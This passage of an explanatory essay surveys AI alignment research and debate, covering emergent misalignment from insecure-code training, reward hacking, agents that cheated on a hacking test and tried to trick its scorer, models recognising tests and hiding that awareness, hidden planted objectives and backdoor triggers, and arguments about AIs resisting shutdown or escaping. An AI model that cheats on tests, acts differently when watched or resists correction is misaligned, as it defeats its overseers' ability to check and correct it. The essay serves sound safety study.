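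These agents date from 2022 or earlier and are tiny compared with those of 2026. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to display the problem, so the examples show that it can happen but give little evidence of how often it does. The partner-following agent is better evidence of frequency because other researchers had built it for a different purpose.

Shah and colleagues illustrate how the same failure might become catastrophic by imagining an AI that writes software. Human programmers compare its proposed changes and click a "merge" button to accept the good ones. An AI that aims to write useful code and an AI that aims to get people to click "merge" would do equally well in training, as long as useful code is the best way to earn a click. A far more capable version with the second aim might break into other computers, steal money and bribe people to click. The researchers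 call this story quite implausible but say they know of no concrete technical reason that rules it out. The AI's aim stays the same throughout the story, but it becomes dangerous once the AI can find ways of pursuing it that its developers never considered.

### Training on insecure code

Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it behave badly on subjects unrelated to code. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up in *Nature*, gives the details and adds new experiments.

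The training set had 6,000 requests for help with code, each with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out coding tasks. The researchers also asked it eight general questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harmfulness, and the researchers excluded incoherent ones. The trained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. It claimed that AIs should enslave humans, and it suggested hiring a hitman to a user who had had enough of her husband.

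In the comparison most useful for judging test scores, Betley and colleagues kept the same insecure code and changed only the requests, so that the user asked for flawed code, for instance to teach a class about security. A model trained on this version did not develop similar misbehaviour. Both models had learned to produce the same flawed programs, so a test that counted flaws might not have distinguished them. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intention behind the answers made the difference, because slipping a flaw into someone's program betrays them in a way that supplying one on request does not.

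The effect was stronger in more capable models, rising from nearly zero in weaker ones to about 50% in GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues also cite a study of open models with between half a billion and 32 billion weights, where the rate rose with size in every family except Google's Gemma. If that pattern holds elsewhere, the chance of competence and the chance of a harmful aim could rise together, and the 80-fold difference in the calculation would be an underestimate. But the pattern comes from models that researchers deliberately trained on bad examples, so it doesn't show that ordinary training makes larger models worse.

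Betley and colleagues distinguish emergent misalignment from goal misgeneralisation. The CoinRun agent consistently ran to the right, whereas their models misbehaved in scattered ways that served no single goal. They also warn that answers to their eight questions may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. The experiment shows that training on a narrow dataset can have broad effects, but it doesn't show a model competently carrying out a harmful plan.

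### Narrow and general solutions

Training on bad examples other than insecure code can also cause broader misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations for extreme sports, and Betley and colleagues report that misaligned answers reached 40%. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes similar results with other kinds of bad advice and with reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice.

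A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine or about everything, and both solutions fit every training example. Turner, Soligo and colleagues showed that the narrow solution exists, but that training tends to find the general one. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe Turner and Soligo's group as arguing that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task.

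To give bad advice only about medicine, a model has to produce bad advice and also check whether the question is about medicine. When every training question is about medicine, the check never improves the model's score, so training is unlikely to produce it. Training also settled on a general solution when a small network learned clock addition, but there it was the solution people wanted. An inductive bias toward general solutions can therefore help an agent learn arithmetic and also make its aims worse.

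But "general" may overstate what these models learn. Li and colleagues took 822 prompts from real conversations and used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each one was to the bad training examples. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the model's answer became after training on those examples, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. When they rewrote the same bad advice as code, the rate of misaligned answers fell sharply. Across all their tests, format changes reduced the rate by an average of 52.5%.

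Betley and colleagues had found something similar with a model they trained on 14,927 number sequences, many containing numbers with negative associations, such as 666. The model misbehaved most when a question was worded like its training prompts. So bad conduct, like recalled answers, seems to spread to new questions partly because they resemble the training prompts.

Researchers also disagree about what changes inside the model. According to Betley and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found an internal "toxic persona" feature that training on insecure code strengthens and that then becomes active on unrelated questions. Li and colleagues doubt that a single mechanism explains all the cases. They identified a pattern of activity linked to misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. When they removed that pattern from a copy trained on bad medical advice,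 the copy became more misaligned. They also found that a model told to play an evil character doesn't show the same link between harm and distance, though it should if the bad training had simply switched on such a character.

Other work gives reasons to be cautious about the rates. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misalignment depended on seemingly minor properties of the training data, and that a few good examples could at first remove it almost immediately. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. It adds that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. A model that gives terrible advice because training damaged its abilities belongs in the bottom row of the delivery table. Counting it as a competent model with a bad aim would overstate the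 danger.

Training on good examples may also remove less misalignment than tests suggest. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. But Betley and colleagues had trained models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a certain word. Such a model passes any test that doesn't include the trigger. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide misalignment in the same way, leaving the model able to misbehave when the context has certain features.

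### Cheating and how training frames it

The insecure-code models learned from examples that researchers had written to be bad. Models can also learn bad behavior through reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the developers did not intend. For example, a model asked to fix a program might change the tests so that the broken program passes.

Anthropic's November 2025 paper *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* describes a model that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning and then misbehaved in other ways that the training had not rewarded. When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model could learn the same cheats without the wider misconduct. Similarly, in the insecure-code experiment, openly asking for flawed code prevented wider misconduct.

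The models could earn the same rewards by the same methods on the tasks where they had learned to cheat, but they differed in whether training had also taught them that breaking the rules is normal conduct. A developer who looked only at the reward could not see this difference.

The framing needs care, though, because a model that has learned to cheat when its instructions permit it may do so again whenever later instructions sound similar. The model also still knows how to cheat, so this method reduces the chance of a harmful aim without reducing competence.

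In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately used an unsanctioned message board. They found a general way to cheat on a hacking test within four hours and spent days trying to trick its scorer. Greenblatt (2026) reports this in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, from an inquiry with METR into the attack on the company Hugging Face. The incident shows that current agents can be persistent and resourceful in pursuing something their developers did not want. It does not show that they had a lasting aim beyond the test, or that a particular part of their training caused the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the role of training among the questions METR wants independent inquiries to answer.

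### Whether good aims carry over

The experiments show that aims can fail to carry over to new situations. People disagree about whether this will usually happen in much more capable systems.

In November 2021, Shah and Yudkowsky discussed a plan to train an AI in many situations where it is too weak to do serious damage, such as answering messages, with people marking its replies as good or bad. Developers would then rely on this training when the AI took on work that could change the world. Yudkowsky pointed out that this work would be nothing like the training. He accepted that systems can succeed in very unfamiliar situations, as humans did when they went from the savannah into space, but he expected the ability to plan to carry over and corrigibility to fail. Corrigibility means, roughly, that an AI lets people correct it or shut it down even though they did not build it exactly right.

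One of his reasons is that good planning works against corrigibility. Soares gave the example of a system that has to get a laser beam across a room without fog scattering it. A good plan for that will also prevent people from filling the room with fog. Similarly, an AI that plans well for almost any result has a reason to prevent people from switching it off before it achieves that result. Yudkowsky said that MIRI had tried and failed to describe mathematically an AI that would pursue a goal and still accept being shut down, without trying to cause the shutdown itself.

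Good behaviour in a weak AI would not settle the matter, because it could have several causes. In the same conversation, Soares gave three reasons why such an AI might accept a correction:

- It is corrigible.
- It is pursuing what is good and happens to agree with the correction.
- It is pursuing something else and calculates that accepting is better than risking a shutdown.

All three would get full marks on a test of whether the AI accepts corrections. Their results would differ only when the AI is strong enough to refuse correction.

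Soares later explained why he expects competence to carry over to new situations better than good aims. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, so training keeps pulling a system towards general competence. He argues that nothing similar pulls a system's aims towards what its developers want. His main example is human evolution, which favoured people who had more descendants. People became clever enough to understand this, but they did not start eating and having sex for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms to avoid having children.

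Soares imagines a company that trains its AI to follow instructions in video games, leave the game when told to, and answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities suddenly extend far beyond the situations it trained on. It still judges evidence correctly, but it starts to resist being shut down. Soares admits that, inconveniently, people have already seen most of the warning signs he expects, so those who doubt him now will probably go on doubting him until it is too late. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind.

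Shah saw no strong reason to expect the plan either to succeed or to fail. He noted that Yudkowsky would rightly reject the claim that a robot trained only on blue cars must be bad at driving red ones, so the unfamiliarity of a situation doesn't by itself show that an AI will stop behaving well in it. He would not be hugely surprised if what people want is natural enough for an AI to learn from the safe situations alone.

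The more hopeful view is that a system that generalises well will also generalise well about what people meant. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues for this view. Evolution could not have made people directly motivated to spread their genes, because nobody had that concept until recently. Language models learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean very early, from a vast amount of human writing, so training can use those concepts to shape the model's aims. Carlsmith grants that a model can understand a concept without being motivated by it, but thinks that early understanding makes the motivation more likely. He adds that fairly simple training has produced good behaviour that holds up fairly well in situations somewhat outside the training. In his view, people who treat a chatbot's bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard should also count its good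 behaviour as evidence.

Carlsmith also requires less of the AI than Yudkowsky and Soares do. An AI that follows instructions only has to reject the chances to go rogue that it actually gets, whereas one that reshapes the world for the long term might need almost perfect aims. He compares such an instruction-following AI to an image classifier, which can be reliable enough to use even though some carefully altered pictures would fool it but not a person. Still, he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs that are smarter than people and have strange motives, and his optimism is mainly about systems of intermediate ability.

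Soares's argument is strongest on how systems correct themselves. An agent with a wrong street on its map gets stuck there whatever its destination, so it has a reason to fix the map, but an agent that heads for the wrong house and reaches it meets no obstacle that would prompt a correction. The partner-following agent did not change course even as it visibly kept losing points. This explains why a wrong aim would persist, but much less about how often training produces one. Evolution is weak evidence on that question, both for the reason Carlsmith gives and because developers can inspect the agent they get and change the training, as Langosco and colleagues did with 2% of their levels.

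Carlsmith's evidence is about today's models in situations fairly close to their training, where Soares also expects things to look fine. After training on insecure code, a previously well-behaved model praised the enslavement of humanity, although it presumably still had the concept of honesty. Shah's position fits the experiments best, since small changes in the data or its framing often determined whether a model behaved well or badly in new situations.

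His position is not reassuring, however. Someone who took it literally and assigned a harmful aim a probability of 0.5 would put the general agent's risk in the earlier calculation at 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04, 200 times the recalling agent's original 0.0002. To lower that risk to 0.0002, they would need evidence about that particular agent strong enough to reduce the probability of a harmful aim from 0.5 to 0.0025.

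## What can be known before an agent meets the dangerous case

Lowering the probability of a harmful aim from 0.5 to 0.0025 would take a lot of evidence, and developers can't safely collect the most direct kind. To find out whether an agent would seize control of a power grid, they would have to give it a real chance to do so, and if it did, they might not be able to try again.

In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". He classes an input as dangerous if it gives an AI a real chance of going rogue successfully, and as safe otherwise. Going rogue includes resisting shutdown, escaping to other computers and taking over the world. Developers have to train and test the AI on safe inputs, then rely on those results for dangerous ones. They get only one attempt each time the AI moves to a new kind of dangerous input, although earlier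 success is some evidence that their approach works.

Carlsmith doesn't think the problem is hopeless in itself. He is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him if he had the chance, even though Bob has never had it. But people have thousands of years of experience with friends who did have the chance, and nobody has comparable experience with AI.

### Training where the AI is weak

In November 2021, Shah put to Yudkowsky a plan to train an AI on tasks such as answering messages and then rely on that training in far more powerful work. This plan faces the same problem. Yudkowsky expected it to fail, and called the training tasks "weak-safe" domains, where the AI is too weak to do damage or to fool the people judging its answers.

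In his conversation with Shah, Yudkowsky thought it impossible to train an AI on the powerful work itself. Developers can't ask it for a billion designs for tiny machines, mark the ones that wiped out humanity as bad, and adjust the weights, because the first lethal design would leave nobody to mark the rest. Even if people survived, they might be unable to tell good designs from bad ones, and reinforcement learning can't get started if the AI never produces a good one.

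He described the gap as a dimension along which the dangerous situations vary but the training examples do not. Suppose an agent's caution is 5 + 2x + cz, where x is how complicated its task is and z is how much power it has. If z is zero in every training example, the term cz disappears and any value of c fits. With c = 1 the agent becomes more cautious as it gains power, and with c = −10 it becomes reckless. A million more examples with z = 0 would not distinguish between these values.

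An agent's aim can also look right because the agent has few options. Yudkowsky noted that people ate healthily in the environment they evolved in because ice cream didn't exist. He also imagined a weak AI that learns its goal by observing people. It might grab someone about to fall off a cliff because that fits its goal better than letting them fall, even if the long-run future it wants has no people in it.

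### What a clean record proves

More testing helps with ordinary failures, and we can calculate by how much. If an agent fails each trial with probability p, its chance of passing all n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. If it does pass them all, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. This bound is roughly 3/n, so for 3,000 trials it is about 0.1% (0.999^3,000 is about 0.05).

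A failure rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures in 10 million uses. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but 3,000 clean trials can't establish that. To be equally confident of no more than one expected failure in 10 million uses, a developer would need about 30 million clean trials.

The trials also have to be independent. If the 3,000 trials are rewordings of 30 situations, they may provide no more evidence than 30 trials, for which the bound is 9.5%.

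Finally, the bound applies only to situations like those in the test, and testers of a powerful AI have to leave out the dangerous cases. Suppose a delivery agent takes every gift to the wrong house, and one trip in 1,000 carries a gift. A random sample of 3,000 trips would miss the problem only about 5% of the time. But if the testers leave out gifts, the agent can pass any number of trials and still make 10,000 wrong deliveries in 10 million trips.

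Testers can't produce some harmless cases either. Carlsmith gives the example of a world in which someone has factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to code-breakers. A model could check two proposed factors by multiplying them, so it could behave well until it sees the right ones, which no tester could show it today.

### When a model recognises the test

Even a test that closely copies real use may fail if the model can tell that it is a test, because the model might then behave well for reasons that don't apply elsewhere.

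*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models mention this possibility. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute had four models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company. Another model played the user and invented the results of the assistant's commands. The tasks gave the assistant opportunities to sabotage safety research, including research meant to change the assistant itself.

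An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned unprompted, in 12.7% of cases without a chain of thought and 17.1% with one, that it might be in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3% of cases, respectively. The team found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models, but they caution that a model inclined to sabotage might wait until it was very confident it wouldn't be caught.

The researchers made the simulation realistic by copying the tools and instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. When models compared records of real work at the institute with simulated records of the same ordinary tasks, the best one identified the simulation only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But all the models they compared still judged the sabotage tasks to be more test-like than real work. A more realistic simulation can't fully solve this, because companies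 rarely give models such work, and a model with that information could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone.

Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes models that search for files with names such as "grader.py" and reason about what the grader requires. Hobbhahn, of Apollo Research, reports that awareness of tests rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning. Removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding it reduced such behaviour.

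How much this distorts a result depends on how often the model suspects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects 36.3% of tests, the testers will measure 1.3%, which is too low but still a clear warning. If it suspects 99% of tests, the testers will measure 0.02%.

Models may also recognise tests much more often than they mention them. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of recognition in the internal activity of six open models. Given a test question and an ordinary conversation, their measure correctly identified which was which more than 70% of the time in the best layer of every model. But a separate model that judged the written output found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The internal measure hardly predicted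 which answers would mention a test, though pushing the activity towards the "test" side made several models mention tests more.

Part of that internal difference may be style, because the test questions and the ordinary conversations came from different collections. But a more controlled experiment also found that mentions of a test are an unreliable guide. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied programming models trained to add type hints (notes about what kind of data a piece of code handles) more often in tests than in real use. They removed every detected mention of the test from one model's reasoning, and a 7% difference in its use of type hints remained. In a smaller model, the remaining difference was 65.3%. So if a developer trains a model to stop mentioning tests, the model may still behave differently in them,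 without the mentions that would have warned the developer.

The problem is probably growing. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models detect tests better. Training on tests may add to this. *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Sonnet 4.5's mentions of testing rose from 20% to 80% during post-training, on a set of invented scenarios very similar to some it had trained on. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the model's tests, Anthropic calls the model's rates of evaluation awareness significant and says that the model doesn't always put this awareness into words. According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on an advanced Anthropic model because the model mentioned tests too often for the results to be reliable.

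### Moving outward in steps

Developers can also approach the dangerous case gradually. Carlsmith mentions the moon landing as a difficult project that worked on its first safety-critical try. The crew of Apollo 10 had rehearsed it two months earlier, flying to within about 15 kilometres of the surface before turning back.

Carlsmith suggests training an AI system on one range of situations and then measuring how it chooses in others. Developers could repeat this with situations less and less like those in training. They have some advantages over psychologists, because they can put the same model through a huge number of situations, change one detail at a time, and repeat the tests after each change in training. Carlsmith thinks developers may come to trust an AI of roughly human ability more than they would trust a person to refuse a chance to take over the world.

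It is hard to extend the results beyond the last step tested. Suppose testers run 3,000 trials at each of three increasing distances and see 3, 6 and 12 failures. If the failure rate keeps doubling, it will reach about 51% at the tenth step. A straight line fitted to the same results gives about 1.4%. That line also gives 2.5, 7 and 11.5 failures for the first three steps, so testers can't tell from these data which pattern is right. Apollo's engineers could predict the last 15 kilometres of their descent much more easily because they knew the laws that governed it.

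The dangerous case may also differ in kind from earlier ones. An AI has more reason to misbehave when it has a real chance of gaining power. With more possible actions, it may find one that its training never taught it to refuse. A more intelligent AI may also understand its own rules differently. Carlsmith adds that there may be other reasons nobody has thought of.

Safe tests also become rarer as AI improves, because a system that is very good at hacking may be dangerous to run on ordinary computers, even for a test. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

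### Looking for an aim that someone planted

If testers can't create the dangerous situation, they can try to discover the model's aim directly. Researchers test how well this works by planting an aim in a model and asking others to find it. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it. Three of four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which runs similar tests on a larger scale with an AI as the investigator.

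Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They used two methods to teach each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which produced 56 models. The investigator, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour.

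The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary chat alone. The most useful tool raised the rate to 58.0% by having a second model write many different openings for the target to continue, outside the usual chat format. Tools for examining the target's internal activity were less successful overall, though they helped with some of the easier targets. A tool that steered targets towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%, partly because the targets reported faults they didn't have, which misled the investigator.

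The hardest targets were models that had learned the behaviour from sample conversations and whose later training explicitly penalised confessions. On these models, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

If audits never raise a false alarm and detect a harmful aim 58% of the time when there is one, a clean audit lowers the operator's probability of a harmful aim from 0.5 to 0.42 ÷ 1.42, or 0.30. At the 22.2% detection rate, the probability only falls to 0.44. Reaching 0.0025 would take seven clean audits at the higher rate or 24 at the lower one, and only if each audit were independent of the others.

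Repeats of the same audit tend to miss the same things, so they are not independent. With chat alone, the investigator spotted a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. When it could also read transcripts from a separate testing program, it spotted the animal welfare concern in 37 runs and the deference in 41. Audits with different methods are therefore more useful than repeats of the best one.

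These rates may be too pessimistic, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model and a stronger investigator might do better. But the investigator knew there was something to find, and a brief, deliberate training run may leave clearer traces than an aim that develops by itself. Nobody can calculate a success rate for finding such aims until someone knows which models have them.

### Keeping the agent on familiar ground

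Another approach is to limit the agent to the kind of work it was tested on. If testers have checked an agent on parcel deliveries in one town, its operator can restrict it to parcel deliveries there. The statistical bound then applies to most of what the agent does.

Carlsmith proposes something similar for much more capable systems. Developers could raise an AI's intelligence only while it has no chance of going rogue, then test it thoroughly at its new level before giving it important work. They could also keep training it on its real tasks, checking a random sample that the AI can't tell apart from the rest, so that real work would be no less familiar to it than its training.

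Checking a sample of tasks works well when single failures are tolerable. If people check one task in 100, they would see about 100 of the 10,000 failures in the earlier example, and they would see the first after about 100 failures on average. That would be soon enough for parcels. But if the first failure is irreversible, there is a 99% chance that nobody was checking that task.

According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers can keep advanced AI's work close to what it was trained on, because people will want it to do tasks that take very long, exceed human ability or are hard to judge. Carlsmith hopes that other AIs can help judge this work, but he also asks whether even a giant team of average online workers could evaluate research in string theory. Weaker AIs might have similar trouble evaluating the work of more capable ones.

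Using an agent only on jobs similar to its tests also gives up some of the benefit of one that reasons from first principles. Even an operator who turns down unfamiliar jobs can't prevent unexpected events, such as a street closing. The operator could tell the agent to stop and ask for help when one occurs, but the agent would first have to recognise that its situation was unusual.

### Strange motives and room for error

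None of these methods is likely to show that an AI's motives are exactly what its developers wanted, but Carlsmith argues that the motives don't need to match exactly. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which agrees with honesty in every training example and every test but differs from it in some other cases. The AI is still safe if it never meets a dangerous case where the two differ, or if its behavior in such a case is odd but not catastrophic. People also disagree about what would count as a lie in a far-fetched story, yet we can still trust them to be honest in an unusual real situation.

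He thinks a slightly wrong concept does less harm in a rule about actions than in a goal to maximise. Recognising a cat in an unfamiliar photograph requires a less exact concept of cats than producing the most catlike image possible. Honesty usually works as a rule about actions, since an honest person rejects dishonest options and chooses among the rest on other grounds.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligent AI "would constantly be in situations that are radically unlike its training environment". It would be smarter and have more options than before, so small differences between schmonesty and honesty would keep coming up.

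The more harmful plans an AI can think of, the more reliably its scruples must reject each one. Suppose they reject 999 in every 1,000, and that the mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one plan gets through is about 1% if the AI can think of ten, and nearly 100% if it can think of 10,000. Carlsmith accepts that this is a serious concern for an AI with very many ways to gain power. He answers that the AI also has to want the power enough to use such a plan, and that developers can limit both its ambition and its options, especially at intermediate levels of ability.

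Carlsmith is right that strange motives don't by themselves imply a catastrophe, and Yudkowsky and Soares would need a further argument to show that the errors will be catastrophic. But his comparison with image classifiers leaves out that an AI that searches for plans generates its own cases, while a classifier doesn't choose its photographs. If the AI's scruples stand in the way of a result it wants, its search will tend to find plans that those scruples wrongly allow, much as an attacker looks for the altered picture that fools a classifier. A low error rate on ordinary cases is then poor evidence about the plan the AI will pick.

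Carlsmith says the standard of reliability should be radically higher for an AI that might destroy the world than for an image classifier. He hopes AIs of intermediate ability can help people develop better-understood methods before anyone builds a superintelligence, so that nobody has to rely on strange motives in a system with so many options.
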